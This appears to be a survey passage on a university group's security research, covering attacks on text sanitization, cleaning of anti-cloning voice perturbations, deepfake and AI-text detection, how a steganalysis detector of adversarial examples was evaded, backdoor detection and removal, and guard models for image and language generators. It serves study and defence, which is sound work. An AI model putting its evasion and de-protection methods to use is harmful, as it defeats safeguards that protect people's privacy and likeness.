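Tong and colleagues call the overall quality comparable to GPT-4's. This seems fair for news, but the remote model hardly helped on scientific papers, at least by this measure. InferDPT did better on the other two measures, variety of wording and closeness to the document's topic. The last step adds under four seconds per 100 tokens. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) also uses InferDPT to study how much usefulness a user gives up for privacy.

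To test privacy, the researchers tried to recover the original words. One attack guesses the words whose embeddings are closest to each replacement. Even with ten guesses per word at $\varepsilon=6$, it failed on more than 90% of the words that RANTEXT had replaced. With CUSTEXT+, an older replacement method, an attacker could recover 40% of the words even at $\varepsilon=0.01$, because the method picks from only 20 candidates, including the original, and leaves common words unchanged.

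The following year, many of the same researchers showed that attacks like these had been too weak. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible guess for an attacker who knows the replacement probabilities. For a replacement $y$, the attacker picks the original $x$ with the largest value of

$$\Pr(y\mid x)\,\Pr(x).$$

Suppose the program changes "surgeon" to "physician" 30% of the time and "doctor" to "physician" 20% of the time. If "doctor" is ten times as common as "surgeon" in such texts, a "physician" in the altered text is nearly seven times as likely to have been "doctor" as "surgeon", despite the lower replacement rate. A stronger version of the attack also uses a language model trained to predict whether a guess fits the surrounding words.

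On film reviews altered by CUSTEXT+ at $\varepsilon=4$, the stronger attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words, against an estimated limit of 52.5% for any attacker. The simpler version can process 1,000 words in less than five minutes on one graphics card. These attacks need sample sentences that resemble the private text. When the researchers used film reviews to attack encyclopedia-style questions and answers, the attacks did only about as well as older methods.

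The 50% figure applies to CUSTEXT+, and Tong and colleagues didn't test the new attacks on RANTEXT. InferDPT can run with either method, so a user should certainly avoid CUSTEXT+. RANTEXT's longer candidate lists should make guessing harder, but its figure of more than 90% comes from one of the attacks that the 2024 paper found lacking. GPT-4 was already better than an older language model at restoring the original words from text protected by RANTEXT.

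### Faces and voices

Someone who posts a portrait or a voice recording can add an adversarial perturbation so that forgery software fails on it. They can't protect it by replacing its contents, because people need to recognise it.

In *Initiative Defense against Facial Manipulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to produce such perturbations for faces. The defender usually can't see inside the forger's model, so the researchers trained a stand-in for it. They trained the two networks in turn, one step at a time, because a perturbation network trained against a finished stand-in succeeded too easily at the start and then stopped improving.

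The researchers first tested programs that edit a face, for example by changing the hair colour. The perturbation spoiled 90% to 100% of the edits across four types of editing network, compared with 0% to 54% for an earlier method. They also protected a video of a speech by Angela Merkel against a program that learns a person's face from video and then controls its expression. The success rate was 94% to 100%, but this overstates the protection because it includes forgeries that were already poor without it.

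*ID-Guard* (2024) points out that a spoiled forgery can still do harm because public figures often remain recognisable in the distorted picture, so it also tries to destroy the identity in the forgery. Huang and colleagues also left out an obvious countermeasure, in which the forger cleans the picture before using it.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this for voice recordings in *De-AntiFake*, using three protection methods and six programs that clone a voice from a short sample. They also built their own two-stage cleaning method. The first stage adds noise to the recording and uses a diffusion model to take it out. This removes much of the protective perturbation but also blurs the voice. The second stage restores detail using a transcript. The attacker can still tell which speech sounds belong where, because the perturbation targets the speaker's characteristics and hardly affects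 the words.

The cleaner doesn't need examples of protected speech. After the first stage, protected and ordinary recordings are much alike as input to a cloning program, so the researchers could train the second stage on ordinary speech alone. An attacker can therefore use the cleaner without knowing which protection the speaker chose.

The table shows how many clones passed as the real speaker in one of two automatic voice checks, averaged over the cloning programs. AudioPure is the best of the older cleaning methods.

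| Protection | No cleaning | AudioPure | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16.4% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 77.7% | 86.1% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.9% | 71.2% | 83.0% |

The other check was a little stricter, and 71% of clones passed it overall after the new cleaning. Twenty listeners also found that clones made from cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected ones.

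Existing cleaners had already undone most of the protection from AttackVC and VoiceGuard, so these defences were vulnerable even without the new method. Attackers can also save a recording and wait for a better cleaner, whereas the speaker has to choose a perturbation before publishing.

Fan and colleagues also tested a defender who had full knowledge of the cleaning method and designed the perturbation around it. In this test, which used one protection and one cloning program, more than 80% of the clones still passed the check. Working backwards through a diffusion model takes too much memory, so the defender had to approximate the calculations, and better ones might produce a stronger defence. In practice, a speaker is unlikely to know which cleaning method an attacker will use.

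## Detecting forgeries and attacks, and correcting model output

Watermarks and protective perturbations work only if someone adds them in advance. A news site that receives an unmarked video has to look for traces the forger left. The Yu and Zhang group builds detectors for such traces in faces, text and pictures, and has used similar methods to spot attacks on classifiers. Some of its newer work deals with unsafe or incorrect model output.

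### Forged faces

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020 attracted 2,114 teams, which trained detectors on about 119,000 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. The group's team, WM, came second and won $300,000, according to USTC. *kaggle dfdc*, the code WM released afterwards, lists the team's members as Zhao, Cui and Zhou. Their detector examined a video frame by frame with Xception, a standard image-recognition network.

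The final test had 10,000 clips. Half showed paid actors filmed by the organisers, and half came from the internet. The organisers ranked teams by log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a detector gives to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.693. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that WM scored 0.4284 and the winner 0.4279, so the two were practically tied.

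WM's average combines two very different scores, 0.1787 on the actors and 0.6805 on the internet videos. The second is barely better than guessing. With log loss, however, a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine video, so guessing gives 50%. The best AUC on the internet videos was 73%, so some of what the detectors had learned carried over to those videos.

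That is still far from what a video platform would need. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that fewer than one in a million videos may be deepfakes. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos raises at least 10,000 false alarms for every deepfake it finds.

*Multi-attentional Deepfake Detection* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector based on the observation that forged faces often differ from real ones only in small areas, such as the edge of the mouth. The network produces four attention maps, which are grids of weights that set how much each part of the face counts. It also isolates fine texture by subtracting a local average from its early features.

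Without a constraint, the four maps tend to converge on the same area. The researchers therefore penalised overlap during training and blurred the area highlighted by one randomly chosen map, so that the network had to use other traces. The detector scored 0.1679 on the challenge's actor videos, better than any of the top five teams.

In *Spatial-Phase Shallow Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for traces of up-sampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small array of numbers into a full-size face. A simple way to double the length of a row of pixels is to put a zero after each value, so that 10, 12 becomes 10, 0, 12, 0, and then smooth the result. If we describe the row as a sum of waves, inserting the zeros creates a copy of the original wave pattern at higher frequencies, which smoothing weakens but doesn't fully remove.

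Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The researchers found that repeated up-sampling changes the phases more than the amplitudes. Their program turns the phases back into a picture and gives it to the network as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. They also removed most of the network's layers, because deep layers recognise whole faces, which appear in both real and forged pictures.

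The detectors in both papers were trained on FaceForensics++, which has four forged versions of each genuine video, and tested on Celeb-DF, which uses a different forgery process. The table gives the AUC on each dataset.

| Detector | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Xception network | 99.7% | 65.3% |
| Multi-attentional detection | 99.8% | 67.4% |
| Spatial-phase shallow learning | 96.9% | 76.9% |

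The attention maps did little to help detect unfamiliar forgeries. A version with one map reached 67.3% on Celeb-DF, almost the same as with four. Two other changes helped more. In a separate comparison, adding the phase picture raised the AUC from 60% to 69%, removing layers raised it to 67%, and doing both raised it to 72%. Even with the best result in the table, the detector ranks about one in four pairs of real and fake examples in the wrong order.

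Heavy video compression, which destroys texture, cut the multi-attentional detector's accuracy on FaceForensics++ from 97.6% to 88.7%. The phase method depends on up-sampling, so it may miss forgeries made without a generative model. Liu and colleagues also warn that a detector trained on swapped identities may fail on videos where only the expression is forged.

Contest organisers have since tightened their procedures. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), they released the test set only 24 hours before the deadline, allowed one submission, and then ran the leading detectors on a second, secret set. The rankings hardly changed, which suggests the leading teams hadn't tuned their detectors to the first set.

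### The link to DeepFaceLab

The group has also had a part in making deepfakes. Wenbo Zhou's staff page credits him with the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab, but he isn't listed as an author on its paper. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) lists eleven authors, including seven freelancers, one of them the lead author, and two people at USTC, Weiming Zhang and the corresponding author, Kunlin Liu. The paper supports a link between the program and the group, but not a claim that DeepFaceLab is simply a USTC product. Gao and another of the freelancers, Pingyu Wu, later published with Zhang and Zhou, according to DBLP's bibliography page *Weiming Zhang 0001*.

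In its basic form, the program trains one encoder on the faces of two people, and a separate decoder for each person. The encoder compresses a face into numbers that represent what the two have in common, such as pose and expression. To put Anna's face on Ben, the program encodes a frame of Ben and decodes it with Anna's decoder. The result has Anna's features and Ben's expression, and the program then blends it into the original frame. The user needs only a video of each person, and their expressions don't have to match.

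Petrov and colleagues defend publishing DeepFaceLab, arguing that detectors need good forgeries to train on and that the public should learn what a convincing fake looks like. The first point has some support, since they report that the Facebook challenge included data made with their methods. But the challenge's organisers also named DeepFaceLab as an example of the software people usually use to make public deepfakes, so it has helped forgers as well as people building detectors.

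### Written text and generated pictures

Detectors of AI-written text have to keep working as companies update their language models. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with text from 29 versions of models in seven families. Some versions were ordinary updates, and others came from fine-tuning (further training on new data) or pruning (removing parts of a network). All 14 detectors tested struggled to keep up with the changes, so a detector's score on last year's models is a poor guide to its score on this year's.

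One likely cause is that detectors learn the subject matter and style of their training texts. Yu, Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Text Fluoroscopy* (2024) by running a text through a language model and taking features from a middle layer instead of the last one, which mostly represents meaning. The program picks the layer whose word predictions differ most from those of the first and last layers. On texts from unfamiliar subject areas, this improved detection over earlier methods by an average of 7.4% for GPT-4 and 2.8% for Claude 3. The gain for Claude 3 is small, and both models are now old.

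*EvoBench* also proposes pruning the model that some detectors use to score text, so that it relies on features different versions share, and using a new training strategy for the other detectors. The group's LiteUpdate framework, from November 2025, addresses the same problem more directly for pictures by efficiently updating a detector as new image generators appear. It selects a small number of informative pictures from the new generator, trains the detector on them, and merges the result with the old detector so that it can still detect pictures from older generators.

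### Adversarial examples

Steganalysis may also expose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018), which appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2019.

Their simpler detector uses SPAM, an older set of steganalysis features. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels vary together in regular ways, and an adversarial perturbation disturbs that regularity. In a row of pixels with values 100, 101, 101 and 103, subtracting each pixel from the one before it gives differences of −1, 0 and −2. SPAM measures how often each difference follows each possible pair of differences. It uses only differences from −3 to 3, so there are $7^3=343$ combinations of three differences. Measuring these frequencies once along rows and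 columns and once along diagonals gives 686 numbers.

A larger set, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), has 34,671 numbers and uses 45 ways of predicting a pixel from its neighbours. The researchers improved both sets by giving more weight to the pixels an attacker would probably change, which they found by simulating attacks on each picture. A group of simple linear classifiers then decided whether the picture was adversarial.

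The tests used 40,000 photographs and VGG-16, a common image classifier. FGSM, the simplest attack, shifts every pixel by the same amount in one step, and IGSM does so in several smaller steps. In these tests, both changed pixels by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. DeepFool and C&W search for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. The table compares the improved SRM detector with an older one that examines activity inside the classifier.

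| Attack | Attacks detected | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged | Attacks detected by older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.1% | 1.9% | 82.6% |
| IGSM | 97.2% | 2.9% | 79.8% |
| DeepFool | 95.3% | 5.0% | 60.1% |
| C&W | 93.4% | 7.7% | 51.9% |

These rates are good, but each detector was tested only on the attack it was trained on. Liu and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attack could run several detectors at once. With the four in the table, between 8% and 17.5% of genuine pictures would then set off at least one detector, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

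Later results were mixed. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) could not reproduce good results earlier work reported for SRM, perhaps because its attacks were subtler or because it rounded pixels to whole numbers. However, its detectors trained on FGSM also caught C&W, sometimes even more reliably. In *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021), the group itself found that SRM did not effectively detect DDN and EAD, two newer attacks that make very small changes.

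A bigger problem is an attacker who knows about the detector. According to the 2018 version, such an attacker couldn't directly use the usual methods, which follow a neural network's gradients, because the detector isn't a neural network. In the conference version, Liu (2019) made the weaker claim that these attacks are "hard to be directly performed".

They turned out to be possible. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes an attack on a steganalysis detector of this kind. The attackers replaced SPAM's counting with a smooth approximation, trained their own detector on it, and used that detector's gradients to fool the original, whose AUC fell to almost exactly 50%, no better than chance. They did not attack SRM, whose many features may be harder to imitate, but the result shows that avoiding neural networks does not by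 itself protect a detector much. Chen and others in the group returned to the problem in 2022 with a detector designed for such second-round attacks.

The group has also used adversarial examples to protect privacy. In *Reversible Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) hide the perturbation's details inside the altered photograph so that its owner can later restore the original exactly. The altered photographs still fooled VGG-16 in 84% of cases with DeepFool and 96% with C&W, compared with about 99% for both before the extra data was embedded.

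### Backdoored models

A classifier that a user downloads or pays to access may contain a backdoor that ordinary tests won't show. *Model X-ray* (2024) describes a check that needs only some clean pictures and the labels the model gives them, so the user can run it without having the weights or training data or knowing what the trigger looks like.

The check maps the model's decision boundaries, the places where its answer changes from one label to another. A picture is a long list of numbers, so three pictures $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ define a flat surface, and every point on it is a mixture:

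$$x=x_1+a\,(x_2-x_1)+b\,(x_3-x_1).$$

With $a=b=0$ the mixture is the first picture, and with $a=0.5$ and $b=0$ it is halfway between the first and the second. The program varies $a$ and $b$ in small steps, has the model label each mixture, and colours each point by its label. A map of 100 by 100 points takes 10,000 queries, which is easy on one's own computer but could be expensive with a paid service.

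Maps of backdoored models look different from those of clean ones. The difference is clearest in an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger makes the model give everything the same label. That label tends to take up an unusually large part of the map, even though none of the pictures contains the trigger, so the user can learn both that something is wrong and which label the attacker chose. A plausible reason for the label's large share is that training has made it easy to reach from everywhere. *Model X-ray* presents the method as a quick scan to use alongside other defences.

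BURN, which DBLP lists as a 2025 preprint with several of the same researchers, uses decision boundaries to remove backdoors from a model. It is meant for a defender who has the training data, some of which an attacker has poisoned.

In the earlier example, an attacker has labelled stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs. BURN applies an adversarial perturbation to each training picture until the model's answer changes. Poisoned pictures need a larger perturbation than clean ones because the model relies heavily on the square. When the answer for a poisoned picture does change, it tends to change to the true label, here "stop sign". This gives the defender a list of suspicious pictures and a good guess at their correct labels. Retraining with the corrected labels teaches the model to ignore the square, whereas deleting the pictures would only stop reinforcing the link between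 the square and speed limit signs.

### Unsafe requests and output

An image generator can also produce harmful pictures when nobody has tampered with it. Users can easily evade a filter for forbidden words by rephrasing their prompts. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the text encoder's embedding of the marker that ends a prompt. This embedding summarizes the whole prompt, and it follows different patterns for safe and unsafe prompts even when the wording is unusual.

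If a small classifier labels the prompt unsafe, SafeGuider searches for words to leave out. It keeps several shortened versions at a time and looks for one that the classifier labels safe and that stays close to the original meaning. The user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal or a black square. The check adds little computation for ordinary prompts because the generator has to compute the embedding anyway, and only prompts labeled unsafe need the search. False alarms are harder to notice than they would be with a refusal, though, because the user may get a picture with something missing.

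A common safeguard for language models is a guard model, a second model that judges whether a request is harmful. Some guards write out their reasoning first, which improves accuracy but takes time. A guard that writes 300 tokens before its verdict has to run about 300 times for each request. *PSRT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) replaces this reasoning with a ready-made trace, a fixed series of embeddings trained from examples of safe reasoning. The guard processes the request and the trace together and gives its verdict in one pass. Because it no longer writes out its reasoning about each request, a person reviewing a disputed verdict has less information to work with.

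Papers that the ACL Anthology lists under *Kejiang Chen* also report weaknesses in the safeguards of language models.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that describe pictures sometimes mention things that aren't there. Given a picture of a table with a plate and a fork, a model may add a glass of water to its description, because the three often appear together in its training data. This is a reliability problem that involves no attacker. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), joint work with researchers outside USTC, tries to reduce such errors while the model is writing, without further training.

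The method is based on a pattern in the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next one. The researchers noticed that invented objects often follow a token, such as a full stop, that all later tokens attend to strongly. The model seems to use this token as a summary of the text so far. As the text grows, the model relies more on the summary and less on the picture, and fills in what would usually come next.

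OPERA works with beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and compares their scores. For each one, it looks at the attention weights among the most recent tokens. Let $\omega_{i,j}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$. OPERA multiplies the weights that each earlier token has received and takes the largest product:

$$\varphi=\max_j \prod_{i=j}^{t-1}\sigma\,\omega_{i,j}.$$

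Here $t$ is the position of the next token, and $\sigma$ scales up the weights so that their products aren't tiny. For a similar sum, steady attention gives a larger product. Scaled weights of 2, 2 and 2 give a product of 8, while 4, 1 and 0.5 give 2. OPERA subtracts a multiple of $\varphi$ from the continuation's score, so the search favours text that doesn't rely on one summary token.

Sometimes every continuation already shows the pattern, and the penalty comes too late to help. OPERA therefore records which earlier token has the largest product at each step. If the same token repeatedly has the largest product, the program goes back to it, rules out the word it chose after that token, and continues with another. In the table example, it might return to the full stop after "a plate and a fork" and start the next sentence differently.

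Going back means generating some text twice, and beam search is already slower than writing a single continuation. The method also needs the model's attention weights, so it suits people who run an open model themselves rather than customers of a closed service. In 2025, several of the same researchers published ScaleCap, another method for correcting image descriptions as the model writes them. It addresses errors caused by uneven detail in the model's descriptions and by biases the model learned from text.
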